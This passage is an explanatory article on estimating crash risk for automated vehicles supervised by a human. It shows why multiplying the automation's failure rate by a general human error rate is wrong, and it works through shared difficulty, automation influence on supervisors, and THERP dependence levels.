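# Modeling a human supervisor as a dependent backup in automated-vehicle reliability analysis

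## A human supervisor as a backup channel

Many automated vehicles still carry a person who watches the automation and steps in when it goes wrong. Reliability engineers can count that person as a backup, much as they would count a spare pump in a power station. A crash then requires both the automation and the person to fail, so the risk seems to be one small number multiplied by another. For the human, the calculation needs the share of automation failures that the person fails to rescue, and a general rate of human error is a poor substitute for it.

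### Three jobs for the person in the seat

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (the system drives wherever a human could). At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. SAE International defines supervising as monitoring the feature, responding when it does something inappropriate, and doing the rest of the driving. In its example, a driver notices that the adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance from the car ahead in a curve, and brakes. No alarm prompts the driver to do this, and the driver must not wait for one. Under UN Regulation 171, which governs Level 2 systems, drivers always remain responsible and must permanently monitor both the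 surroundings and the system, according to the text from UNECE (2024), the UN's economic commission for Europe. The version in EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, says that only systems at Levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage from the driving task.

At Level 3 the system does all the driving under limited conditions, such as traffic jams on motorways, and the person in the driver's seat becomes a "fallback-ready user". SAE International does not require this user to watch the road, only to be receptive, in the way that a person can notice a fire alarm without having monitored it. The user must respond when the system issues a request to intervene or when the vehicle fails in an obvious way, as with a burst tyre. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) reports that Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system lets drivers take their eyes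 off the road under specific conditions. UN Regulation 157 requires such systems to allow at least 10 seconds for the handover. But the system can only request a handover if it detects its own trouble. If it misses a stopped lorry and gives no warning, a user who was looking elsewhere has not neglected any duty, and analysts should not count on a rescue when they calculate the risk.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019), an industry group, calls the test safety driver in a prototype an in-vehicle fallback test driver, who must anticipate failures and control the vehicle during them. Its guidance covers prototypes of Level 4 and Level 5 systems. Once finished, these systems would not need anyone ready to take over, but the test driver's job is closer to a Level 2 driver's, because the driver must watch constantly and is not guaranteed an alert. AVSC recommends preparation well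 beyond an ordinary licence, with evasive manoeuvres on a closed course and classroom teaching on what the sensors cannot do. For early-stage testing, it also recommends at least two people on board. Companies still rely on such drivers. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a September 2026 report of dozens of injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in the previous year, including sprains and whiplash from sudden stops.

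The word "supervisor" fits both the test safety driver and the Level 2 driver, since both have to detect the failure themselves. It describes what they are expected to do. SAE International states that a driver who stops monitoring the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it, so a level or job title is no evidence of how often the person succeeds.

### Two channels

Reliability engineers call each means of preventing the same accident a channel. A supervised vehicle has two channels, the automation and the supervisor, and in the simplest model it crashes only if both fail. Engineers call this a 1-out-of-2 system because one working channel is enough to prevent a crash.

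An automation failure is any action or omission by the automation that would lead to a crash if nobody intervened, even if nothing is broken. SAE International's term "system failure" is narrower. It covers malfunctions but excludes the passing lapses of a Level 1 or 2 feature that come from the limits of its design, which a crash model has to count. Strigini's main concern in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* is "systematic" failures, which come from software bugs and imperfect machine learning and recur with high probability in particular situations. He is much less concerned about random hardware faults.

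A supervisor failure occurs when the supervisor does not prevent the crash in the time available. This includes never noticing the problem, noticing it too late, and taking the wheel but doing the wrong thing.

The model omits crashes that people can cause by intervening. In July 2025, a safety monitor in a Tesla robotaxi in Austin asked for help, and the remote operator who took over sped up, drove onto the curb and hit a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A full risk estimate would need a separate term for such crashes. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) allows for one by describing the total failure rate of human and automation together as *including* the product of the automation's failure rate and the supervisor's rate of unsuccessful mitigation.

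### The product rule and its misuse

Write A for "the automation fails during this mile" and S for "the supervisor fails". By definition, the probability of S given A is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of A. Multiply both sides by P(A) and the result is

P(A and S) = P(A) × P(S | A)

where the vertical bar means "given". P(S | A) is the conditional failure probability: of all the automation failures, the fraction that the supervisor does not rescue. (One minus this fraction is the supervisor's coverage.) The rule holds for any two events, linked or not, so multiplying is never the mistake. The product in Koopman and Osyk's account has this form too, because a rate of unsuccessful mitigation only counts occasions on which there was something to mitigate.

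The mistake is to use P(S), the overall probability that the supervisor fails, instead of P(S | A), the probability that the supervisor fails given that the automation has failed. The two are equal only if the failures are independent, meaning that knowing the automation has failed doesn't change the estimated probability that the supervisor fails.

Suppose the automation fails dangerously with probability 0.0001 per mile, or once in 10,000 miles on average, and the supervisor has a basic human error probability, k, of 0.01. This is the probability that the supervisor fails, estimated as if it were unrelated to the automation's failure. If the two failures are independent, the crash probability is 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per mile, or one crash per million miles. If supervisors instead miss 30 of every 100 automation failures that actually occur, it is 0.0001 × 0.3 = 0.00003 per mile, or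 about one crash per 33,000 miles. Crashes are then thirty times as frequent, even though the automation is no worse and the supervisor's average error probability may be unchanged.

Software reliability specialists have studied the same problem in safety systems that run two different programs side by side. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability*, point out that even someone who knew each channel's failure probability, for example from extensive operational testing, could not multiply the two to find the probability that both fail. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, say it is well known that one cannot assume the channels fail independently. The algebra in these software papers applies to any kind of channel, including a driver. Strigini similarly points out that the safety added by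 an automatic monitor in a vehicle depends on which hazardous states the main control system lets arise.

Using pessimistic values for each channel does not reliably account for dependence between them. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 Software-Based System*, describe an informal practice in which assessors multiply such values and hope that the pessimism covers any dependence. An assessor who doubled k to 0.02 in the example above would estimate one crash per 500,000 miles, which is still fifteen times too optimistic if the conditional failure probability is 0.3. To correct the estimate, the assessor would have to raise k to 0.3, which requires already knowing the conditional probability.

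### Failing when there was nothing to rescue

Unlike P(S | A), P(S) requires a counterfactual definition of supervisor failure, because it includes the 9,999 miles out of 10,000 on which the automation works and the supervisor does not need to intervene. The supervisor fails on a given mile if he or she would not have rescued the vehicle in time had the automation failed there. Someone reading a phone on an empty straight road may well have failed in this sense, although nothing happened that a crash record would show.

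The definition also requires the analyst to specify the type of failure. A slow drift towards the lane edge may leave the supervisor several seconds to respond, while a sudden swerve at motorway speed leaves far less. The same person might handle the drift adequately but have almost no chance of correcting the swerve, so k is a meaningful probability only when it is stated with a type of failure and a time limit.

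Crash statistics from manual driving average over a great deal of uneventful driving, in which nobody had to recover from anything. RAND, the American research organisation, gives 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for US drivers in 2013, or about 0.0000008 per mile. An analyst who used that as the human factor in the example would predict one injury per 13 billion miles. The units would also be wrong, because multiplying two per-mile rates gives a rate per mile squared.

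An error rate per hazard, measured in attentive people driving manually, would have the right units but would still be the wrong quantity for a supervisor. These drivers chose the speed, had their hands on the wheel and were already controlling the car when the hazard appeared. A supervisor has to notice that the automation is not responding to the hazard, decide that it is not about to, and take over, all within the same few seconds.

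In the running example, suppose the automation fails at most once per mile and the supervisor's true average failure probability over all miles is 0.01. In a million miles, the automation fails on 100, and under the counterfactual definition the supervisor would be unable to rescue on 10,000. These rates don't determine how many of the 100 miles are among the 10,000.

| Miles per million on which… | Independent failures | Conditional failure probability of 0.3 |
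|---|---|---|
| automation fails, supervisor rescues | 99 | 70 |
| automation fails, supervisor does not rescue (crash) | 1 | 30 |
| automation works, supervisor would have rescued | 989,901 | 989,930 |
| automation works, supervisor would not have rescued | 9,999 | 9,970 |

In the miles where the automation works, the two cases differ by 29 in a million. Nobody could detect that difference by watching supervisors during ordinary trips, however many they watched. Nearly all the information about P(S | A) comes from the 100 failures.

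Crash counts from a supervised fleet also cannot separate the automation's failure rate from the supervisor's miss rate, because they reflect both. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, about one per 55,000 miles, all in vehicles with a safety monitor on board. Several may not have begun with an automation failure (one was a collision with an animal). If all of them did, the count would fit an automation that fails every 550 miles with a supervisor who misses 1 failure in 100, but it would fit equally well an automation that fails every 16,500 miles with a supervisor who misses 30 in 100. Jacobs notes that the crash reports are heavily redacted, which makes it hard to tell how much of the fault lies with the software and how much with the timing of human intervention.

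### How far the estimate can move

Two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The joint probability therefore cannot exceed the smaller of P(A) and P(S), which in the example is 0.0001, or one crash per 10,000 miles. This is a hundred times the figure that independence gives. At that limit, all 100 failures occur on miles where the supervisor was unable to do the job, so the supervisor prevents no crashes.

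The general lower bound is P(A) + P(S) − 1, or zero where that sum is negative, as it is here. All 100 failures could fall within the 990,000 miles on which the supervisor was ready, so the two averages alone are compatible with anything from no crashes to one every 10,000 miles. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues make much the same point about diverse software in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*. They observe that it is easy to claim that a 1-out-of-2 system will be more reliable than either of its channels, but difficult to assess how reliable it is. For a supervised vehicle, even the upper bound holds only if the human adds no crashes of the kind that the remote operator caused in Austin.

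Positive dependence, with P(S | A) above P(S), is usually expected. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* explains that if one channel has failed, the situation was probably difficult, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. Dependence can also be negative, meaning that the supervisor does better than average when the automation fails. Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities then overstates the risk. AVSC's training aims at something like this, since test drivers who know the system's limitations can anticipate its errors and take control before the situation becomes unsafe.

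A test driver may know that the vehicle handles left turns across traffic badly and hold a foot over the brake before each one. If most of the failures occur at those turns, the driver's conditional failure probability might be 0.002 instead of 0.01, and the vehicle would crash once in five million miles, a fifth as often as the product implies. An assessor who wanted to claim this would have to show that the failures occur where the driver expects them. If the driver misses 30 in 100 of the unexpected failures, the advantage over independence disappears once about 1 failure in 30 happens away from the left turns, even if the driver catches every failure at those turns.

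## Why the two failures are not independent

A supervisor and the automation can fail on the same occasion for two reasons. One is shared difficulty, where the same conditions impair both. Heavy spray on a motorway, for example, may blind the cameras and also hide a stopped car from the supervisor, even though neither failure causes the other. The second is influence, where the automation changes how well the supervisor does the job. Weeks of smooth driving may lead the supervisor to relax, and a late failure may leave no time to act. Both can raise the conditional failure probability, P(S | A), so they are easy to confuse, but they don't show up in the same tests. An experiment with attentive people driving manually through spray could reveal shared difficulty but not influence, because those drivers have no automation to rely on.

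### Situations that are hard for both

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, uses the example of two similar pumps in an emergency cooling system that needs only one to work to explain shared difficulty. If one pump has failed to start, conditions are probably stressful for all pumps of this type, so the other is more likely to fail than it would be on an average day.

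How much more likely a joint failure is depends on how the conditions vary. If each pump fails with probability 0.1 whatever the conditions, both fail with probability 0.01. If instead every pump fails under one set of conditions in ten and none fails under the other nine, each pump still fails with probability 0.1, but both also fail together with probability 0.1, so the second pump doesn't improve reliability. Littlewood notes that "conditions" can include maintenance policy. For a supervised vehicle, they could include a rushed test programme that weakens both the software and the supervision.

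Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, mathematically modeled programs that different teams write to the same specification. In reliability engineering, a demand is an occasion on which a system must act correctly; for a vehicle, it might be one junction or one lane change. The main quantity in the model is θ(x), the probability that a program chosen at random from all those that teams might have written fails on demand x. Later authors call θ the difficulty function.

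Suppose that two teams work without any contact. On a given demand x, each program fails with probability θ(x), and knowing that one has failed reveals nothing more about the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². This is conditional independence: the failures are independent once the demand is known. But nobody knows which demand will come next, so the probability that both programs fail is the average of θ(x)² over all demands, weighted by how often each one occurs. Writing E for that average,

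P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty varies between demands. It is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same on every demand that can occur in practice.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the results were independent, although neither coin affects the other.

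This can happen even when failures are rare. In one calculation, Eckhardt and Lee assumed a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure probability of only 0.0002. On about 99% of inputs, every program was correct. Five such programs taking a majority vote would fail about a hundred times less often than a single program, whereas the independence assumption predicts that they would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often.

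A driver and a piece of software do not have the same difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods, and this is the version that fits a supervised vehicle. Let θA(x) be the probability that the automation fails on demand x and θS(x) the probability that the supervisor does. If the failures are conditionally independent, then

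P(A and S) = E[θA × θS] = E[θA] × E[θS] + Cov(θA, θS)

The covariance, Cov(θA, θS), is the average of (θA − E[θA]) × (θS − E[θS]). It is positive if the demands on which the automation does worse than its average also tend to be those on which the supervisor does worse than his or hers. Multiplying out the brackets and averaging gives E[θA × θS] − E[θA] × E[θS], which is why the formula holds. Dividing both sides by P(A) gives the figure that a crash model needs:

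P(S | A) = P(S) + Cov(θA, θS) / P(A)

P(A) is small in any vehicle a company would put on the road, so even a tiny covariance can make P(S | A) much larger than P(S).

Software theorists define θ over hypothetical programs, but *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) shows that the same algebra applies to two specific channels and to whole classes of demands. It can therefore be used for a fleet that runs one particular program. For a vehicle, x might be "left turn across traffic, at night, in rain". Then θA(x) is the share of such turns on which this automation fails, and θS(x) is the share on which a supervisor from the fleet would fail to rescue it. The classes can depend on anything that affects the failure probabilities, including whether a day or a night shift is at work. Night driving could therefore produce covariance because cameras work less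 well and supervisors are sleepier, even though neither effect causes the other.

Experimental evidence supports the theory, at least for software. Littlewood and colleagues describe a study in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Systems that took a majority vote among three versions were still ten times as reliable as single versions on average, but some were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

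### A two-class example

Suppose 1% of demands are hard and the rest are easy. The automation fails on 0.01% of easy demands and 5% of hard ones, and the supervisor fails on 0.1% of easy demands and 30% of hard ones. All of these numbers are invented, and the failure rates are per demand, not per mile.

| | Easy demands | Hard demands | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of demands | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
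| Automation fails | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.000599 |
| Supervisor fails | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.00399 |
| Both fail | 0.0000001 | 0.015 | 0.00015 |

Within each class, the failures are independent, so the probability that both occur is the product of their probabilities. The true overall joint probability is 0.00015, about 63 times the 0.0000024 obtained by multiplying the two overall averages, 0.000599 and 0.00399. Nearly all of it comes from the hard demands, which contribute 0.01 × 0.015.

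When the automation fails, the supervisor also fails with probability 0.00015 / 0.000599, or about 0.25, although the supervisor's average failure probability is only 0.004. The probability is higher because about 83% of automation failures happen on hard demands, where the supervisor misses 30 in 100. The supervisor still prevents three in four crashes, but multiplying the average failure probabilities assumes that the supervisor prevents 249 in 250.

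With two classes, the covariance is the share of hard demands times the share of easy ones, times the gap between the automation's failure probabilities on hard and easy demands, times the same gap for the supervisor. Here that is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.0499 × 0.299, or about 0.000148. If either gap were zero, the covariance would be zero. Bishop and colleagues note more generally that two channels fail independently if the difficulty does not vary for one of them, even if it varies for the other. A supervisor who looked away at random 1% of the time and rescued everything otherwise would meet this condition, and the product rule with k = 0.01 implicitly assumes such a supervisor.

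Shared difficulty could also produce the running example's conditional failure probability of 0.3. In that example, the automation fails on 100 of every million miles. Suppose 10,000 of the million miles are hard and 90 of the 100 failures occur on them. If the supervisor fails with probability 0.33 on hard miles and 0.0068 on the others, the average is still about 0.01, but the supervisor misses about 30 of the 100 failures.

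The conditional failure probability also depends on where the vehicle drives. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, warns that a vehicle can reach a low average failure rate per mile by driving mostly in easy conditions, and that a safety claim may no longer hold when the mix of conditions changes. Popov was writing about automation without a supervisor, but when there is one, the mix affects both channels. In the next table, only the share of hard demands changes, and every failure probability in the example stays the same.

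| Share of demands that are hard | Product of averages | True joint probability | Conditional failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00000019 | 0.000015 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.0000024 | 0.00015 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.00016 | 0.0015 | 0.29 |

The same supervisor with the same automation misses 10 in 100 failures on the quiet route and 29 in 100 on the difficult one. A miss rate from one route may therefore be wrong for another, even if the supervisor's skill and attention are unchanged.

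Dividing demands into classes does not remove the problem if difficulty also varies within a class. Suppose a fifth of the hard demands are very hard, and the automation fails on 0.21 of them and the supervisor on 0.9, compared with 0.01 and 0.15 for the other hard demands. The averages for the hard class are still 0.05 and 0.3, so an analyst working with two classes would not see the difference. But the joint probability rises to 0.00039 and the conditional failure probability to 0.65. Littlewood and colleagues expect such positive covariance inside most classes, so they treat a figure that assumes independence within each class as the best an assessor could claim, with the true risk probably higher.

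Analysts can sometimes set an upper limit on the probability that the supervisor fails when the automation does, even without knowing where the automation fails. Bishop and colleagues studied a nuclear protection system in which engineers could estimate the hardware channel's failure probability for each of fewer than 20 types of demand, but knew only an average for the software in the other channel. Their worst case puts as much of the software's failure probability as will fit on the type of demand where the hardware is weakest, then puts any remainder on the next weakest. In the driving example, the automation's whole average of 0.000599 fits within the hard class, so in the worst case every automation failure is on a hard demand and the supervisor's conditional failure probability is 0.3.

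The supervisor's failure probability on the worst class of demands, unlike the average over all demands, can therefore be a safe substitute for the unknown P(S | A). This limit depends on the classes, as Bishop and colleagues warn. With the very hard demands from the previous example, it rises to 0.9, the supervisor's failure probability on the worst class.

The error from assuming independence depends on how widely difficulty varies. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) bounds this error for two channels with the same difficulty function. If r is the ratio between the failure probabilities on the hardest and easiest demands, and the average failure probability is no more than 2/(r + 1), the joint probability can be at most (r + 1)²/(4r) times its value under independence. For about 3,000 programs that solved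 one simple mathematical problem, r was only 2.25, so the joint probability could exceed that value by no more than about 17%. If r is 300, as it is for the supervisor in the two-class example, the factor can reach about 75. Dependence would be mild if driving situations differed little in difficulty, but that seems hard to believe of a task that includes both empty motorways and crowded junctions in the rain.

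### When the machine changes the human

In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) analysed a case in which influence also matters. A specialist reads breast X-rays for signs of cancer, and a computer tool marks features that deserve a look. The analysis covers only patients who have cancer. The tool fails if it does not mark the relevant features, and the specialist fails if they do not recall the patient for further tests.

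In the procedure that best fits the tool's purpose, the reader examines the films alone and only then looks at the marks. The "parallel" model of Strigini and colleagues represents this procedure. The reader and the tool search separately, and one successful search is enough. The reader must then judge correctly whether the features suggest cancer, and nothing backs up that step. Hence

P(missed cancer) = P(both searches miss) + P(a search succeeds but the reader misjudges)

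If readers follow the procedure, their search depends on the film and not on the tool's marks. The probability that both the reader and the tool miss is then the product of their average miss probabilities plus a covariance, as for two programs. The parallel model therefore allows for shared difficulty but assumes that the tool does not influence the reader's search.

Strigini and colleagues doubt that real readers satisfy this assumption. Readers may look at the marks first, perhaps unconsciously, or judge a feature differently because the tool found it. They may not search and judge in separate steps, in which case nobody can measure a failure probability for each step. And a reader's performance over years of working without the tool may not match the same reader's performance with it.

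The "sequential" model drops these assumptions. The reader sees the films and the marks together, and for each class of cases there are two probabilities of reader failure, one for when the tool succeeds and one for when it fails. Strigini and colleagues call the difference between them t(x):

t(x) = P(reader fails | tool fails, case x) − P(reader fails | tool succeeds, case x)

If t(x) is zero, the reader does equally well whether or not the tool has marked the right features. If it is one, the reader is right exactly when the tool is. Let H(x) be the probability that the reader fails when the tool succeeds, and M(x) the probability that the tool fails. Averaging over all cases gives

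P(reader fails) = E[H] + E[M] × E[t] + Cov(M, t)

The covariance here is positive if the tool tends to fail on the cases where its failure most affects the reader. It differs from the covariance in the Littlewood and Miller formula.

Strigini and colleagues work through an example with values that they chose for illustration, though they consider the orders of magnitude realistic.

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
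|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in clinical use | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tool fails | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Reader fails when the tool succeeds | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Reader fails when the tool fails | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| t(x) | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Readers miss 0.189 of the cancers. In the formula, this is 0.166 + 0.009 + 0.014, where the covariance (0.014) is larger than the product of the averages (0.009). A tenfold reduction in the tool's failures on easy cases lowers the total only to 0.187, because readers hardly depend on the tool for those cases. The same reduction on difficult cases, which are one-ninth as common, lowers it to 0.171. With a perfect tool, readers would still miss 0.166 of the cancers unless they changed too.

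The same table can be used to separate the two sources of dependence, shared difficulty and the tool's influence on readers. Readers fail on 46% of the cases that the tool misses and on 16% of those that it marks correctly. Part of this gap arises because difficult cases make up 39% of the tool's failures but only 10% of all cases. With 39% difficult cases, readers would fail 24% of the time even if the tool marked every case correctly. Shared difficulty therefore accounts for the rise from 16% to 24%, and influence accounts for the rise from 24% to 46%.

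The reliability of that split depends on how cases are grouped into classes. Strigini and colleagues point out that t(x) can be large in a class even when the tool has no effect on readers. The "difficult" class might contain some cases on which reader and tool both tend to succeed and others on which both tend to fail. The reader's two failure probabilities would then differ only because the films differ. They therefore suggest treating t(x) as a "coherence index", a measure of how closely the reader's results match the tool's, rather than as proof of causation. A study that finds drivers performing worse when automation fails has the same ambiguity, unless it compares them with other drivers in the same situations.

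### What carries over to driving

The sequential model suits a supervised vehicle better, because a person may not perform the same with and without the automation. In computer-aided cancer screening, however, a reader makes the final decision on every film and so can miss a cancer even when the tool has marked it, whereas a vehicle supervisor who is asleep causes no crash while the automation is handling the driving. If we exclude crashes that supervisors cause by intervening, the term E[H] disappears, and only the supervisor's performance during automation failures matters.

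For driving, a different comparison is more useful than t(x). Let u(x) be the probability that a person would fail to handle situation x with no influence from the automation, and let d(x) be the amount that influence adds, so that during an automation failure the supervisor fails with probability u(x) + d(x). Then

P(A and S) = E[θA] × E[u] + Cov(θA, u) + E[θA] × E[d] + Cov(θA, d)

Cov(θA, u) represents shared difficulty, and the two terms with d represent influence. We could not determine d(x) by measuring t(x). Strigini and colleagues give the example of readers who distrust the tool and ignore it. Their t(x) is zero, but they may still do worse than they would without the tool, because it distracts them.

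How dangerous the influence is depends on which demands it affects. In the two-class example, if it adds 0.2 to the supervisor's failure probability on easy demands only, the supervisor's average failure probability rises from 0.004 to 0.2. The conditional failure probability rises only from 0.25 to 0.28, because few automation failures happen on easy demands. If the influence instead adds 0.2 on hard demands only, the average rises only from 0.004 to 0.006, but the conditional failure probability rises to 0.42. Someone who monitored supervisors' general alertness would therefore notice the less dangerous change and probably miss the more dangerous one.

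Trust is one way automation can increase d(x). Strigini and colleagues expect readers to change their behaviour as they learn about the tool. Readers may become complacent about its marks, or they may get better at spotting its mistakes. They might also become less attentive without realising it if the tool seems more dependable, though it misses cancers so rarely that they may never notice an improvement. A supervisor whose car fails once in 10,000 miles gets similarly little feedback and may trust the car more with every uneventful mile, so coverage could fall as the automation improves.

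A supervisor whom trust has made complacent is a poor backup at every junction, whether or not the automation fails there. The two failures may therefore still be conditionally independent, meaning that once the junction is known, learning that the automation failed does not change the probability that the supervisor fails. But it would be a mistake to take the supervisor's failure probabilities from people who have never had reason to trust the car.

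People can also take the absence of a cue to mean that nothing is wrong. The X-ray tool's designers put its marks on low-resolution copies of the film partly to discourage readers from ignoring unmarked areas, but the risk remains. A car's screen that shows the vehicles and pedestrians the software has detected could mislead a supervisor in the same way, since an undetected pedestrian does not appear on it. Cues can also help, as when a car wobbles or hesitates before it fails, but a car that drives smoothly towards an obstacle gives the supervisor no such warning.

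The X-ray study has no real equivalent of the supervisor's time limit, because a film does not change while someone looks at it. Suppose a car normally begins to brake four seconds before it would reach a queue of stopped traffic. The approach looks normal to the supervisor until that moment, and the first sign of failure is that the car does not slow down. By the time the supervisor is sure, perhaps two seconds are left. An attentive person driving manually would have had all of the earlier seconds to respond. A supervisor could recover that time by braking early at every queue, but would then be driving the car rather than supervising it.

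The cues and time available to the supervisor depend on how the automation fails, so the situation alone does not determine the supervisor's chance of success. An analyst therefore has to either define the demand to include the type of failure, as with k, or estimate the supervisor's failure probability directly from cases where the automation failed.

### Do people and software fail on different demands?

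A reasonable objection is that software and people have such different weaknesses that dependence between their failures should be low, or even negative. Software can fail on things that no person would find confusing, such as an oddly painted lorry, and only people get bored and tired.

Littlewood and Miller showed that programs written by different methods could in principle fail together less often than independent programs would. With two classes of demands, the covariance is negative if the automation does worse on one class and the supervisor does worse on the other. Suppose the automation has the same failure probabilities as in the earlier example, but its hard demands are odd-looking objects that people recognise at once. The supervisor fails on 0.001 of these and, because of boredom, on 0.004 of everything else. The probability that the supervisor fails, given that the automation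 has failed, is then 0.0015. The supervisor's average is about 0.004, so multiplying the two averages overstates the risk of both failing by a factor of more than two.

But having different weaknesses is not enough to make the covariance negative. If heavy rain, glare and sudden events impair both channels, their covariance can be positive even if each also has its own weaknesses. Littlewood and colleagues think it reasonable to expect fewer joint failures from two different methods than from one method used twice, but they still think positive correlation is likely. They report that Littlewood and Miller calculated one positive and one negative correlation from two experiments, the negative one from a rather contrived case that needed dozens of programs to detect. They saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application.

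Even if u(x) is low on the demands where the automation is weak, d(x) may not be. The supervisor has to recognise the oddly painted lorry and also realise that the software has not. The more obvious the lorry is, the more readily the supervisor may assume that the car has detected it too. In the example, the advantage over independence disappears once influence raises the supervisor's failure probability on odd objects from 0.001 to 0.004, the same as everywhere else. If influence raises it to 0.05, the conditional failure probability becomes 0.042, more than nine times the supervisor's average, even though the supervisor's eyesight and judgement differ from the software's as much as before.

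The automation's influence can also make the supervisor more reliable. A test driver who covers the brake before every left turn has learned that the automation is weak there, so d(x) is negative for that driver at left turns. Negative dependence is therefore possible in a supervised vehicle, but general differences between people and software are not enough to establish it. An assessor would need evidence that supervisors do better than their own average on the demands where the automation fails. Those supervisors would have to be used to this automation and get only the warning and time that its failures allow.

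## Dependence levels from human reliability analysis

An analyst with no record of how supervisors perform during automation failures still has to quantify the dependence. Analysts of nuclear power plants have had the same problem with control-room operators since the 1970s. Their field, human reliability analysis, estimates how likely people are to make errors in safety tasks. One of its standard tools is a scale of five dependence levels, each with a formula that raises a person's error probability.

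### The five levels of THERP

The scale is part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) developed in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* to help analysts judge how human error affects a plant's safety equipment. The handbook appeared as a draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983. A THERP analyst splits a job into tasks, draws them as a branching tree and gives each task an error probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence of successes and failures. The later branches need conditional probabilities because a technician who miscalibrates the first of three instruments may get the other two wrong through the same misunderstanding.

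Swain and Guttmann preferred to get conditional probabilities from data. If people have done both tasks many times, the analyst can count how often the later one failed after the earlier one failed. Without data, an analyst can judge the conditional probability directly or use their dependence scale as an aid. They regarded dependence as a continuum and marked five points on it: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. They put no point between high and complete because it would have changed the joint probability very little.

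The formulas start from the basic human error probability, k. In THERP, k is the probability that a person would fail the later task if it did not depend on the earlier one. The last column of the table applies the formulas to the running example, in which the automation fails once per 10,000 miles.

| Level | Conditional failure probability | With k = 0.01 | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
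| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.06 | 168,000 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.15 | 66,000 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.505 | 20,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that a single expression covers all five rows. In this example's notation it is

P(S | A) = a + (1 − a)k

where the degree of dependence, a, is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read it is that in a share a of automation failures the supervisor is bound to fail, and in the rest he or she fails at the basic rate.

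Analysts choose a level by considering how close the tasks are in function, location and time. Swain and Guttmann thought it relatively easy to decide whether zero or complete dependence applies, but they gave no set rules for choosing among the three middle levels. In the example, an analyst who chooses high instead of low dependence predicts more than eight times as many crashes. The scale is also coarse. If a supervisor misses 30 in 100 automation failures, the degree of dependence is 0.29, but an analyst restricted to the five levels would have to use a conditional failure probability of 0.15 or 0.505 instead of 0.30.

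The scale does not include negative dependence. Swain and Guttmann knew that people sometimes take extra care after a mistake, but thought this was relatively rare in nuclear plants and left it out. The scale therefore cannot represent a test driver who covers the brake before every left turn.

### Why better basic skill buys little

Suppose a company finds better supervisors and cuts k from 0.01 to 0.001.

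| Level | k = 0.01 | k = 0.001 | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.01 | 0.001 | 90% |
| Low | 0.0595 | 0.0510 | 14% |
| Moderate | 0.151 | 0.144 | 5% |
| High | 0.505 | 0.5005 | 0.9% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The tenfold improvement prevents nine crashes in ten with zero dependence but fewer than one in a hundred with high dependence, because a + (1 − a)k can never fall below a. The basic error probability k must reach a/(1 − a) to contribute as much as a does, which is about 0.05 at low dependence and 0.17 at moderate dependence. Any k well below those values hardly affects the result.

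Lowering the dependence has a much larger effect. If the company moves from high to moderate dependence and leaves k at 0.01, it prevents 70% of crashes. However, the formula treats a and k as quantities that a company can change separately, and real training may change both. AVSC recommends that test drivers practise evasive manoeuvres, which probably lowers mainly k, and that they learn what the sensors cannot do, which could lower a by teaching them when to expect trouble. THERP offers no way to predict the size of either effect. A company that tests its drivers in drills where they know a fault is coming will learn about k but very little about a.

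### From two human tasks to a machine and a human

Swain and Guttmann were mainly concerned with tasks that one person does in succession, whereas in a supervised vehicle the first failure is the machine's. They did mention dependence "between system events and the human reaction to them", so their continuum of dependence covers this case, but the weights may still be wrong for it.

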